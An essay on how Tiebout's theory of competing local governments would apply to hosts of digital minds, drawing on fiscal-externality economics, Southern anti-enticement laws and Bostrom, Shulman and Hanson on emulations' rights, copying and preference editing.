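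Governments can also harm one another through taxes. If a town taxes machinery to pay for schools, the owners may move the machinery to the next town. The first town counts this as a loss and ignores its neighbour's gain, so every town may tax and spend too little. Brueckner ran simulations in *Fiscal Decentralization with Distortionary Taxation* to compare this loss with the benefits of sorting, and found that either could be larger. The benefits were likely to be larger when residents wanted very different things and a tax drove away little capital.

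### Newcomers who don't pay what they cost

In *Efficiency limits of fiscal mobility*, Buchanan and Goetz (1972) argued that free movement can leave people in the wrong places, because each person ignores how her move affects everyone else's costs and taxes. Suppose two towns each spend $100,000 a year on flood defences, which cost the same however many people they protect. Town A has 100 residents, who pay $1,000 each. Town B has 400, who pay $250 each.

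Living in A rather than B is worth $500 a year to one resident of A, but she moves to B because it saves her about $750 a year in tax. Both towns still need their defences, so her move saves no money overall. The 99 people left in A each pay about $10 more, and the 400 already in B each pay about 60 cents less. Together they lose about $750, which offsets her saving. The net result is a loss of $500 a year, because she now lives in a town she likes less. If the others in A love living there, the town is still worth keeping open, so her departure doesn't lead to a useful merger either.

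Buchanan and Goetz thought private ownership might solve the problem. The website Wealth and Want quotes their argument that "allocational efficiency might emerge" if private owners held all valuable space and competed effectively. An owner has reason to charge newcomers for the crowding they cause, because crowding lowers what other residents will pay. The same page quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who saw in such models the "intriguing suggestion" that Tiebout's theory suits privately owned communities better than public ones. If so, the theory may suit hosts better than the towns Tiebout had in mind.

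American towns mostly raise money by taxing property, which makes it harder to charge newcomers what they cost the town. According to *The Property Tax as a Capital Tax*, Tiebout ignored this and in effect assumed that every household paid a flat charge. Hamilton (1975), in *Zoning and Property Taxation in a System of Local Governments*, argued that zoning could turn a property tax into such a charge.

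Suppose every house in a rich suburb is worth $400,000, so a 2% annual property tax raises $8,000 per household for services. In a poorer suburb, where houses are worth $150,000, the same rate raises $3,000. A family in the poorer suburb values the rich suburb's services at $2,000 a year more than its own. If it can build a $150,000 house in the rich suburb, it will move, because it will get the better services and still pay only $3,000 in tax. But those services cost $5,000 a year more to provide and are worth only $2,000 more to the family, so the move wastes $3,000 a year.

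Now suppose the rich suburb requires every house to be worth at least $400,000. The family would have to pay the full $8,000 for the suburb's services, so it would stay where it is. Hamilton, quoted by HUD, the American housing department, wrote that a property tax of this kind should distort the housing market no more than "the price of eggs" does.

The scheme needs a separate town for every combination of house value and services. A family that wanted an $800,000 house in the rich suburb would pay $16,000 in tax for $8,000 worth of services. To avoid overpaying, it would need another suburb with the same services, more expensive houses and a 1% tax rate. The zoning also works by keeping poorer families out. A family that can't afford a large house may reasonably object to losing access to a good school, even if the arrangement is efficient in the economist's sense.

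The economist Stephen Coate doubts that towns would choose the right zoning rules, even though suitable rules exist. He finds that long-run welfare may be lower with zoning than without it. Existing homeowners have a motive to set the zoning minimum too high, since a shortage of new houses raises the value of their own.

### Does dividing a city into towns pay?

Calabrese and colleagues tried to calculate whether residents gain overall when many towns govern a metropolitan area. In their model, households differ, move freely and choose how much housing to buy, and builders supply more houses where demand rises. They chose the model's numbers to resemble real conditions, then compared the best possible outcome with the outcomes under property taxes with many towns and with one government for the whole area.

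Under property taxes, the many towns lost so much of the gain possible with head taxes that the single government often did better. This happened because, as in the example of the two suburbs, poorer households move into richer towns and buy small houses, so they pay little tax for services that others mostly fund. Each household moves for its own benefit without considering the cost to its neighbours.

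This result is a serious problem for Tiebout's theory because free movement itself causes the harm, even without ignorance or moving costs, so making it easier to move wouldn't help. But the result depends on how towns charge, and Hamilton's zoning would block many of the harmful moves. In *The Market for Local Public Goods*, Banzhaf (2014) discusses the objection that households crowd into desirable towns without paying the full cost they impose, but still defends Tiebout's view that a market-like process provides local public goods. For hosts of digital minds, how they charge may matter more than whether the argument is right about American suburbs.

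### What a newcomer would cost a host

A host could prevent most fiscal externalities in its private services by charging for metered use. A mind that used $3,000 worth of processing and storage would pay $3,000, and its arrival wouldn't raise anyone else's bill as long as the host could buy more machines at the same price. If hardware became scarce, newcomers would push up its price. That would hurt existing residents, but it would not be the kind of waste Buchanan and Goetz described, because each mind would still pay the full cost of the hardware it kept others from using.

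The problem could return if a host charged a percentage of each resident's income. A mind that earned little would gain by joining a host full of high earners, just as a family in a small house gains by moving to a rich suburb. The host might respond by refusing minds below a minimum income. A flat fee for shared services would avoid this, though it would take a larger share of a poor mind's income.

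Shared services are harder to price because a newcomer may cost more than the average resident. In the earlier example of quarrels, the host has fixed costs of $1 million a year, and each pair of residents costs it two cents a year. With 20,000 residents, the average cost is about $250 per resident, but one more resident adds 20,000 pairs, which cost $400. If the residents own the host and split its costs equally, the newcomer pays about $250 and the other residents together pay the remaining $150. A host could solve this by charging newcomers more or by refusing to admit them, and a host run for profit would have good reason to do so.

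A departure also has a cost. If 10,000 minds share the $1 million and one leaves, someone else has to cover its $100 share until a replacement arrives. This could justify a small departure fee, but if the host normally finds a replacement within a year, the fee should be at most about $100, not the $1,000 in the earlier example. An outside observer would struggle to tell how much of a fee covered a real cost and how much was meant to trap residents.

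### Stolen copies

Weak policing by a neighboring host could be far more dangerous for digital minds than weak policing in a neighboring town is for residents. Someone who stole a copy of a mind could question it, force it to work or copy it again. Each copy would be a mind with its own interests, and it might be impossible to recover them all once the data had spread. Even a mind that lived with a careful host could be a victim if it had left a backup with a careless one. The thief could also use the copy to find out the original's passwords, or test lies on the copy to see which the original would believe.

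Backups at several hosts protect a mind from being lost, but they give thieves more places to attack. Suppose a mind keeps copies with five hosts. Four have a 1% chance of a theft each year, and the fifth has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 13.5%. Even if the first four hosts became perfectly secure, that chance would still be 10%.

Contracts could handle part of this. A mind could choose hosts that promised compensation and carried insurance, and it could encrypt its backup so that the host couldn't read it. An insurer liable for thefts would want to inspect the host's security. These arrangements work because the mind knows which hosts hold its data and can negotiate with them in advance.

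A contract between a mind and its host does not bind a thief who copies the mind, or another host that is willing to run stolen copies. It also does not protect a friend whose secrets the stolen copy knows. Hosts would need a common rule against running any mind without proof that it had agreed to be there, and some way to check. They might begin by refusing to exchange data with any host that broke the rule. That would hurt a host whose residents wanted to visit friends elsewhere, but it might not deter one that kept its residents as prisoners and sold their work to humans. Stopping such a host would probably take a government with power over its machines.

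### Copying and wages

A host's rules on copying could affect minds at other hosts. Suppose 10,000 minds translate documents for $20 an hour, with 1,000 at each of ten hosts. One host lets a translator make 10,000 copies of itself, and the wage falls to $12 everywhere. Even if the other nine hosts forbid copying, their residents still compete with the copies because customers can buy translations from any host.

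The host that allows copying has little reason to stop. If it makes $1 an hour from each of the 10,000 copies, it earns $10,000 an hour. Its own 1,000 translators lose only $8,000 an hour, so it could compensate them in full and still profit. The 9,000 translators elsewhere lose $72,000 an hour, which the host can ignore, just as a Brazilian county can ignore dirty water that has crossed its border.

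A lower wage, unlike sewage in a river, also benefits someone. Customers gain everything that the original translators lose, and they gain again because they can afford more translations. A common limit on copying would therefore protect workers by keeping prices higher for customers, as a guild does when it restricts entry to a trade. But a mind that could no longer pay for its hardware might die, and cheaper translations wouldn't make its death less serious. The case for a limit therefore rests more on fairness and survival than on efficiency. Cheaper labour would threaten minds much less if they lived on dividends, as Tiebout assumed residents did.

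Hosts could agree by contract to restrict copying, but each would gain by breaking the agreement while the others kept it. One host that refused to sign could also undo much of the benefit. A government could limit copying by hosts in its territory, but digital work could still come from abroad, so the limit might need an international treaty. Taxing some of the gains to support minds that lost their income might do less damage than a ban, though it would also be difficult if employers could move abroad to avoid the tax.

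### Concern for minds elsewhere

Minds might also care about how other hosts treated their residents. A resident of a kind host could be distressed to know that another host ran minds in misery. Moving wouldn't help her, because the misery would continue wherever she lived, so her choice of host couldn't reveal how much she would pay to end it.

Suppose a host earns $200,000 a year by mistreating its residents, and a million minds elsewhere would each pay $1 a year to stop it. Together they value an end to the mistreatment at $1 million a year, not counting its value to the victims. But each can refuse to contribute and hope the others pay, so Samuelson's problem returns on a much larger scale. Paying the host would also encourage others to mistreat minds in the hope of being paid to stop.

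A boycott might work better in some cases. If kind hosts promised not to trade with cruel ones, minds that cared about how cruel hosts treated others could choose the kind hosts and pay a little more for the promise. Competition among hosts could then address part of their concern. The boycott would have little effect on a host that didn't need to trade with the kind hosts, or on an owner who was cruel for pleasure.

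The case for common rules is strong when the victims can't leave, since competition between hosts doesn't help them. A harsh world that its residents have chosen and could leave is a much harder case. If outsiders could ban every way of life that upset them, minds would lose much of the variety that sorting is supposed to provide. A narrower rule could require every host to let its residents speak privately to outside inspectors and leave if they wished. Outsiders who disapproved of a strict religious world would still have to tolerate it, but they would have better evidence that its residents wanted to stay.

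## What the model takes for granted about the resident

Families in American suburbs can move away without their town's permission, so a law guaranteeing that freedom would change nothing for them, and Tiebout did not need to list it among his assumptions. He also took for granted that a resident chooses a town and pays for it herself, that she lives in one place at a time, and that the town did not create her. These premises have never held for everybody, since slaves and serfs could not leave and children live where their parents take them. They held well enough for the households Tiebout had in mind, but all of them could fail for digital minds. His stated assumption that residents' preferences are fixed could also fail, because a host might be able to change a digital mind's preferences.

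### Leaving without permission

A human who moves takes her brain with her, but a digital mind's host holds both the running mind and its stored copies. The mind can leave only if the host sends its current state to the new host and then stops running it. If the old host sends the state but keeps running the mind, there will be two minds, and the one still at the old host will remember asking to leave.

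If the old host erases the mind before the new host has it running, a transmission error could kill it. It would be safer for the old host to pause the mind, wait until the new host confirms that the transferred mind works, and only then erase or hand over what it has kept. Even this procedure assumes that the mind that wakes up is the one that left. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that a transfer between computers can count as survival. A mind that disagreed would regard every move as a death, and might tolerate almost any treatment from its host rather than leave.

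Stored copies could also make the threat to leave worthless. Suppose a host earns its income from its residents' work, and one of them leaves after noticing that the host's backups have got worse. The host could start last week's copy, which has noticed nothing, and lose only a week of the mind's experience. It could end a strike the same way.

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Holden Karnofsky warns that whoever controlled a digital person's virtual environment could have almost unlimited control over that person. He imagines a ruler who programs a whole community to return to an earlier state whenever someone else is about to take power. Karnofsky thinks the same technology could do a lot of good, for example by making physical violence impossible or permanently protecting certain rights. A designer could build a right to leave into a world's software, but whoever controlled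 the hardware could still interfere from outside.

Hosts would have some reason to let minds leave. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of brain emulations, or "ems", the economist Robin Hanson says most ems would fear mind-theft as a route to torture and slavery. People deciding whether to have their brains scanned would presumably share that fear and avoid a host known to hold residents against their will. Losing them would matter less to a host that could fill its machines by copying its existing residents.

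### Fines for hiring away workers

Governments have made leaving harder without locking anyone up. After the American Civil War, Southern planters complained that rivals were luring away their workers with better offers, and every Southern state except Tennessee made this a crime. A 1905 Arkansas law, amended in 1923, set a fine of $25 to $500 for anyone who, "without the consent of the employer", enticed away or knowingly employed a worker before his contract ended.

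*Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets* (Naidu 2010) describes how such laws worked. In 1885 a farm labourer in Alabama, Dan Ellington, left his employer more than four months before his contract ended and went to work for William Tarpley. Tarpley said he hadn't known about the contract, but the state Supreme Court ruled that this was no defence. In 1911 John Bridges, a Black worker who lived near Wake Forest, quit after a dispute over wages. His former employer followed him from job to job, threatening to take each new employer to court.

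Naidu estimated the effect of the fines from the work histories of 172 Black tenants in Jefferson County, Arkansas, some going back to 1890. Sharecroppers, who farmed someone else's land for part of the crop, usually signed year-long contracts, so the fines affected them more than they affected casual labourers. Naidu checked whether sharecroppers became less likely to move, compared with other workers, when the maximum fine rose.

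Naidu found that a 10% increase in the fine cut a sharecropper's chance of moving in a given year by about half a percentage point, from an average of 17%. He says that doubling the fine, from $126 to $252, cut it by five points. That seems too high, because he measured the fine on a logarithmic scale, and on that scale his estimate implies a fall of about three and a half points. In his abstract, he claims an even larger effect, a 12% fall in the chance of moving for a 10% higher fine, but half a point out of 17 is only about 3%.

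Across the Southern states, a 10% higher fine lowered farm wages by 0.11% to 0.17%. The effect is small, but the wage figures cover casual labourers, whom the fines hardly affected, so sharecroppers may have lost more. The Arkansas results depend on people's memories of when they moved, and on a single county where the fine changed only twice. Something else that happened to sharecroppers when the fine changed could explain part of these results.

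These fines punished the employer who made the better offer rather than the worker who accepted it. A host might similarly trap minds by suing any rival that admitted them, perhaps claiming that the minds carried its trade secrets or ran in a format it owned. Southern states also targeted recruiters from elsewhere. Bernstein (1996), in *The Law and Economics of Post-Civil War*, describes laws that effectively banned recruiting Black workers for jobs in other states. The US Supreme Court upheld these laws in 1900.

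Workers can gain from giving up some freedom to leave. Until 1875, British employees could be prosecuted for breaking an employment contract. Naidu and Yuchtman, in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, found that after Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in counties that had seen more prosecutions. But they also argue that limits on leaving had let workers commit to contracts that shared risk. A host might similarly promise to keep a mind running through years without work if the mind promised to stay once it was earning again. Such bargains would still be possible if the host could claim repayment from a mind that broke its promise but could not stop it from leaving.

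### What a right to leave would contain

To be useful to a digital mind, a legal right to leave would need at least six parts.

1. The host must send the mind's complete current state, by a deadline, in a format that another host can run.
2. Once the new host confirms the transfer, the old host must stop its own copy and hand over or erase the stored ones.
3. The mind must be able to make its request to someone outside the host.
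4. A host may sue for a debt, but may not keep the mind until it pays.
5. Other hosts must be free to make offers and to admit whoever accepts.
6. The mind, or someone acting for it, must be able to take the host to court.

The deadline would have to account for how fast the mind runs. A 30-day wait that sounds reasonable to a human would last about 82 years for a mind running at 1,000 times human speed. The rule on debts matters because Southern planters often combined a sharecropper's contract with a loan that rolled over each year, which kept him in place even after his contract ended.

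The third part is the hardest to guarantee, since a host could intercept a request or edit the mind that made it. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could imprison or copy digital minds inside a computer without anyone outside knowing, and suggest a service like those that protect children from abuse. They also suggest that an inspector could be a digital mind that examines everything on the machines, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memories of the visit. This would protect the residents' privacy, though whoever ran the inspector would have to make sure the host had not altered it.

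The sixth part depends on whether the law treats a mind as a person or as property. If it is property, a court may hear a dispute over where it lives without asking what it wants. In a 1923 Arkansas case that Naidu recounts, a plantation company had recruited a sharecropper named Dan Hutson from two planters and paid them for the right to employ him. The court had to decide whether the planters had consented by accepting the money, and Hutson's own wish to change jobs did not settle the question.

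A legislature could let digital minds sue without first deciding whether they are conscious, just as companies can sue although nobody thinks they have feelings. In 2023, Bostrom and Shulman thought it was too early to call for government regulation. Waiting is easier to justify while no emulation exists, but the first emulation would need the right to leave before a host started running it, because the host could prevent it from asking for that right afterwards.

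### When someone else pays

A right to leave is of little use to a mind that can't pay another host. If an owner or employer pays, it will probably also choose the host, and that choice will reveal what the payer wants.

Suppose host A charges $10,000 a year and gives its residents plenty of rest, while host B charges $8,000 and gives them very little. The extra rest at A is worth $5,000 a year to a mind and makes its work worth $1,000 more. A mind that kept its own earnings would choose A, but an employer that kept them would choose B, because it would save $2,000 in fees and lose only $1,000 in earnings. If employers chose for most minds, hosts would compete to please employers. Children in Tiebout's households don't choose where they live either, but their parents usually care about their happiness for its own sake.

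Economists disagree about how many emulations would be in this position. Caplan argued at Econlib (2016) that humans would at first decide which brains to copy and where the copies woke up, so they could select docile workers. He thought slavery would be possible unless law or morality prevented it. In his view, an employer's only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is not knowing how much each can do, and an employer of emulations could find out by testing a few dozen copies under extreme pressure.

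Hanson, in *The Future of Slavery*, replies that close control and the threat of pain suit simple work such as picking cotton, whereas most emulations would do complex jobs that depend on motivation. He also argues in *The Age of Em* that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. This second argument depends on how low wages are, and Hanson expects them to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. If those cost $2,500 a year, an owner would make $100 a year from a mind that earned $2,600, but $7,500 from one that earned $10,000, the top of Hanson's range.

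Hanson accepts that if slavery were legal, copies of one productive slave could fill every job that employers wanted slaves for. Slave owners in the past had to capture, buy or raise each worker, but an owner of emulations would need to gain control of only one.

A mind can still choose its host when someone else pays. An employer or a government could give each mind a fixed hosting allowance to spend where it chooses. The mind would then compare hosts' rules much as Tiebout's residents compare communities, and it would also compare fees if it could keep what it didn't spend.

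### One resident in two places

When the woman in the earlier example chose town A, she gave up town B, which showed that A's beach was worth at least $200 a year to her. A digital mind could run a copy of itself in each town. If it pays $900 for the copy in A and $700 for the copy in B, an observer learns only that it thinks each life is worth its price, and can't tell whether it loves the beach or is indifferent to it.

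Most minds might be unable to afford a second copy, in which case the premise would still hold for them. It might also hold for minds that are copied, because the copies would soon differ. In Hanson's account, a new copy starts with the original's memories and habits but has its own experiences from then on. After a few years, the copy in B would have its own friends and tastes, and could decide for itself whether to stay.

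A copy sent to another host has not, at first, chosen that host in the ordinary sense. It remembers deciding to send a copy there, and may have hoped to be the one that stayed behind. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or a second instance of the same one. If it is a new person, someone else chose its home. If it is the same person, that person lives in two places at once, which Tiebout's model does not allow for.

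### Residents whom the host makes

In Tiebout's model, a town grows because it offers something people want. Real towns also grow through births, but slowly, and the council doesn't decide who is born. A host could grow by creating new adult residents as quickly as it could copy a file.

Suppose two hosts, A and B, each start with 1,000 minds. Over a year, 100 minds move from B to A because they prefer A's rules, and nobody moves the other way. B then makes 1,000 copies of one contented resident.

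| | Host A | Host B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residents at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Minds that changed hosts | +100 | −100 |
| Copies made by the host | 0 | +1,000 |
| Residents at the end | 1,100 | 1,900 |

Suppose every mind that changes hosts in a year moves to host A, but host B copies its own residents and ends the year with far more of them. Population would then be a poor guide to which host minds prefer. A satisfaction survey would be no more reliable. If only ten of a host's 1,000 residents liked its rules and the host copied each of them 1,000 times, the share of contented residents would rise from 1% to 91% with no improvement in the service.

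A defender of host B could reply that the copies are real minds and are contented. That is a good reason to care about them, but it doesn't show that B's rules would suit anyone else. Bostrom and Shulman also warn against relying on consent when employers want compliant workers and one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". The copies might agree to conditions that almost any other mind would refuse.

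An observer could ignore copies and count only the minds that changed hosts when they were free to stay. By that measure, A gained 100 and B lost 100. The host would have to report its copies honestly, but it might prefer to hide them. According to Gizmodo, Hanson expects that a minimum wage for emulations would tempt businesses to evade it with hidden copies, and that stopping them might require draconian enforcement.

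Copies would cause more trouble if residents voted on their world's rules, because B could win any vote by making more copies of its contented resident. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a society able to mass-produce supporters for any cause must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate who creates minds. In an earlier paper, Shulman and Bostrom mention one possible change, in which someone who makes copies has to share a single vote with them. That would remove the advantage of copying, but it would become unfair as the copies grew apart, because after 20 years 1,001 minds with different lives and opinions would still share one vote.

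Hanson also thinks one vote per emulation works badly, and considers giving faster minds more votes. Under that rule, 1,000 copies at human speed would have as many votes as one mind running 1,000 times faster. But he expects hardware costs to be roughly proportional to speed, so votes would roughly follow spending on hardware, and a rich host could still win an election by buying more of it.

*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticizes some of Bostrom and Shulman's proposals as too conservative and too anthropomorphic. It argues that they try to adapt universal human rights to a world where the concept of the individual behind those rights no longer fits. Tiebout's model has the same difficulty because it assumes clear boundaries between residents.

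### Fitting residents to the bundle

A town that wants happier residents has to improve its services or attract people who like the ones it has. A host that could edit minds could also change what its residents want. Suppose each of its 1,000 residents values moderation at $100 a year, or $100,000 in total, and moderation costs $60,000 a year. The host should then provide it. But if the host can spend $5 per resident to make them stop minding insults, it can dismiss the moderators, charge the same fee, and save $55,000 in the first year and $60,000 in every later one.

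The result would even pass Samuelson's test for the right amount of a shared service, because the edited residents would not be willing to pay for any moderation. An economist who studied only their present preferences would find the arrangement efficient. The host could also edit its residents to dislike every rival, and could then raise its fee without improving its service.

Towns also shape what people want, through schools and local custom. People get used to where they live, but they usually keep enough of their old tastes to complain about what they dislike. Shulman and Bostrom describe minds whose makers give them preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. A host could offer such a mind almost nothing and still satisfy it.

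Hanson makes a more reassuring assumption, that brains would remain so poorly understood that nobody could usefully reorganise an emulation beyond a limited set of tweaks. But a host might need only one tweak that made residents more content, and could find it by trial and error. Bostrom and Shulman note that someone with exact copies of a mind could experiment on them to find its psychological weaknesses, then apply what worked to all the other copies.

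Whether editing is wrong depends partly on who asks for it. A mind might want help to break an addiction or to become less sensitive to insults. Shulman and Bostrom also partly defend choosing the preferences of new minds, because someone who builds a mind from scratch has to give it some preferences, and there may be no obvious default. This argument gives little support for editing an emulation, which starts with the preferences of the human it came from.

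Consent given after an edit proves little, because the edit may have removed any wish to undo it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of the mind observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. This would restrain a host only if someone other than the host stored and ran the saved state. There would also have to be a limit on how old the saved state could be, since people change for good reasons too, and few adults would want their teenage selves to be able to veto those changes.
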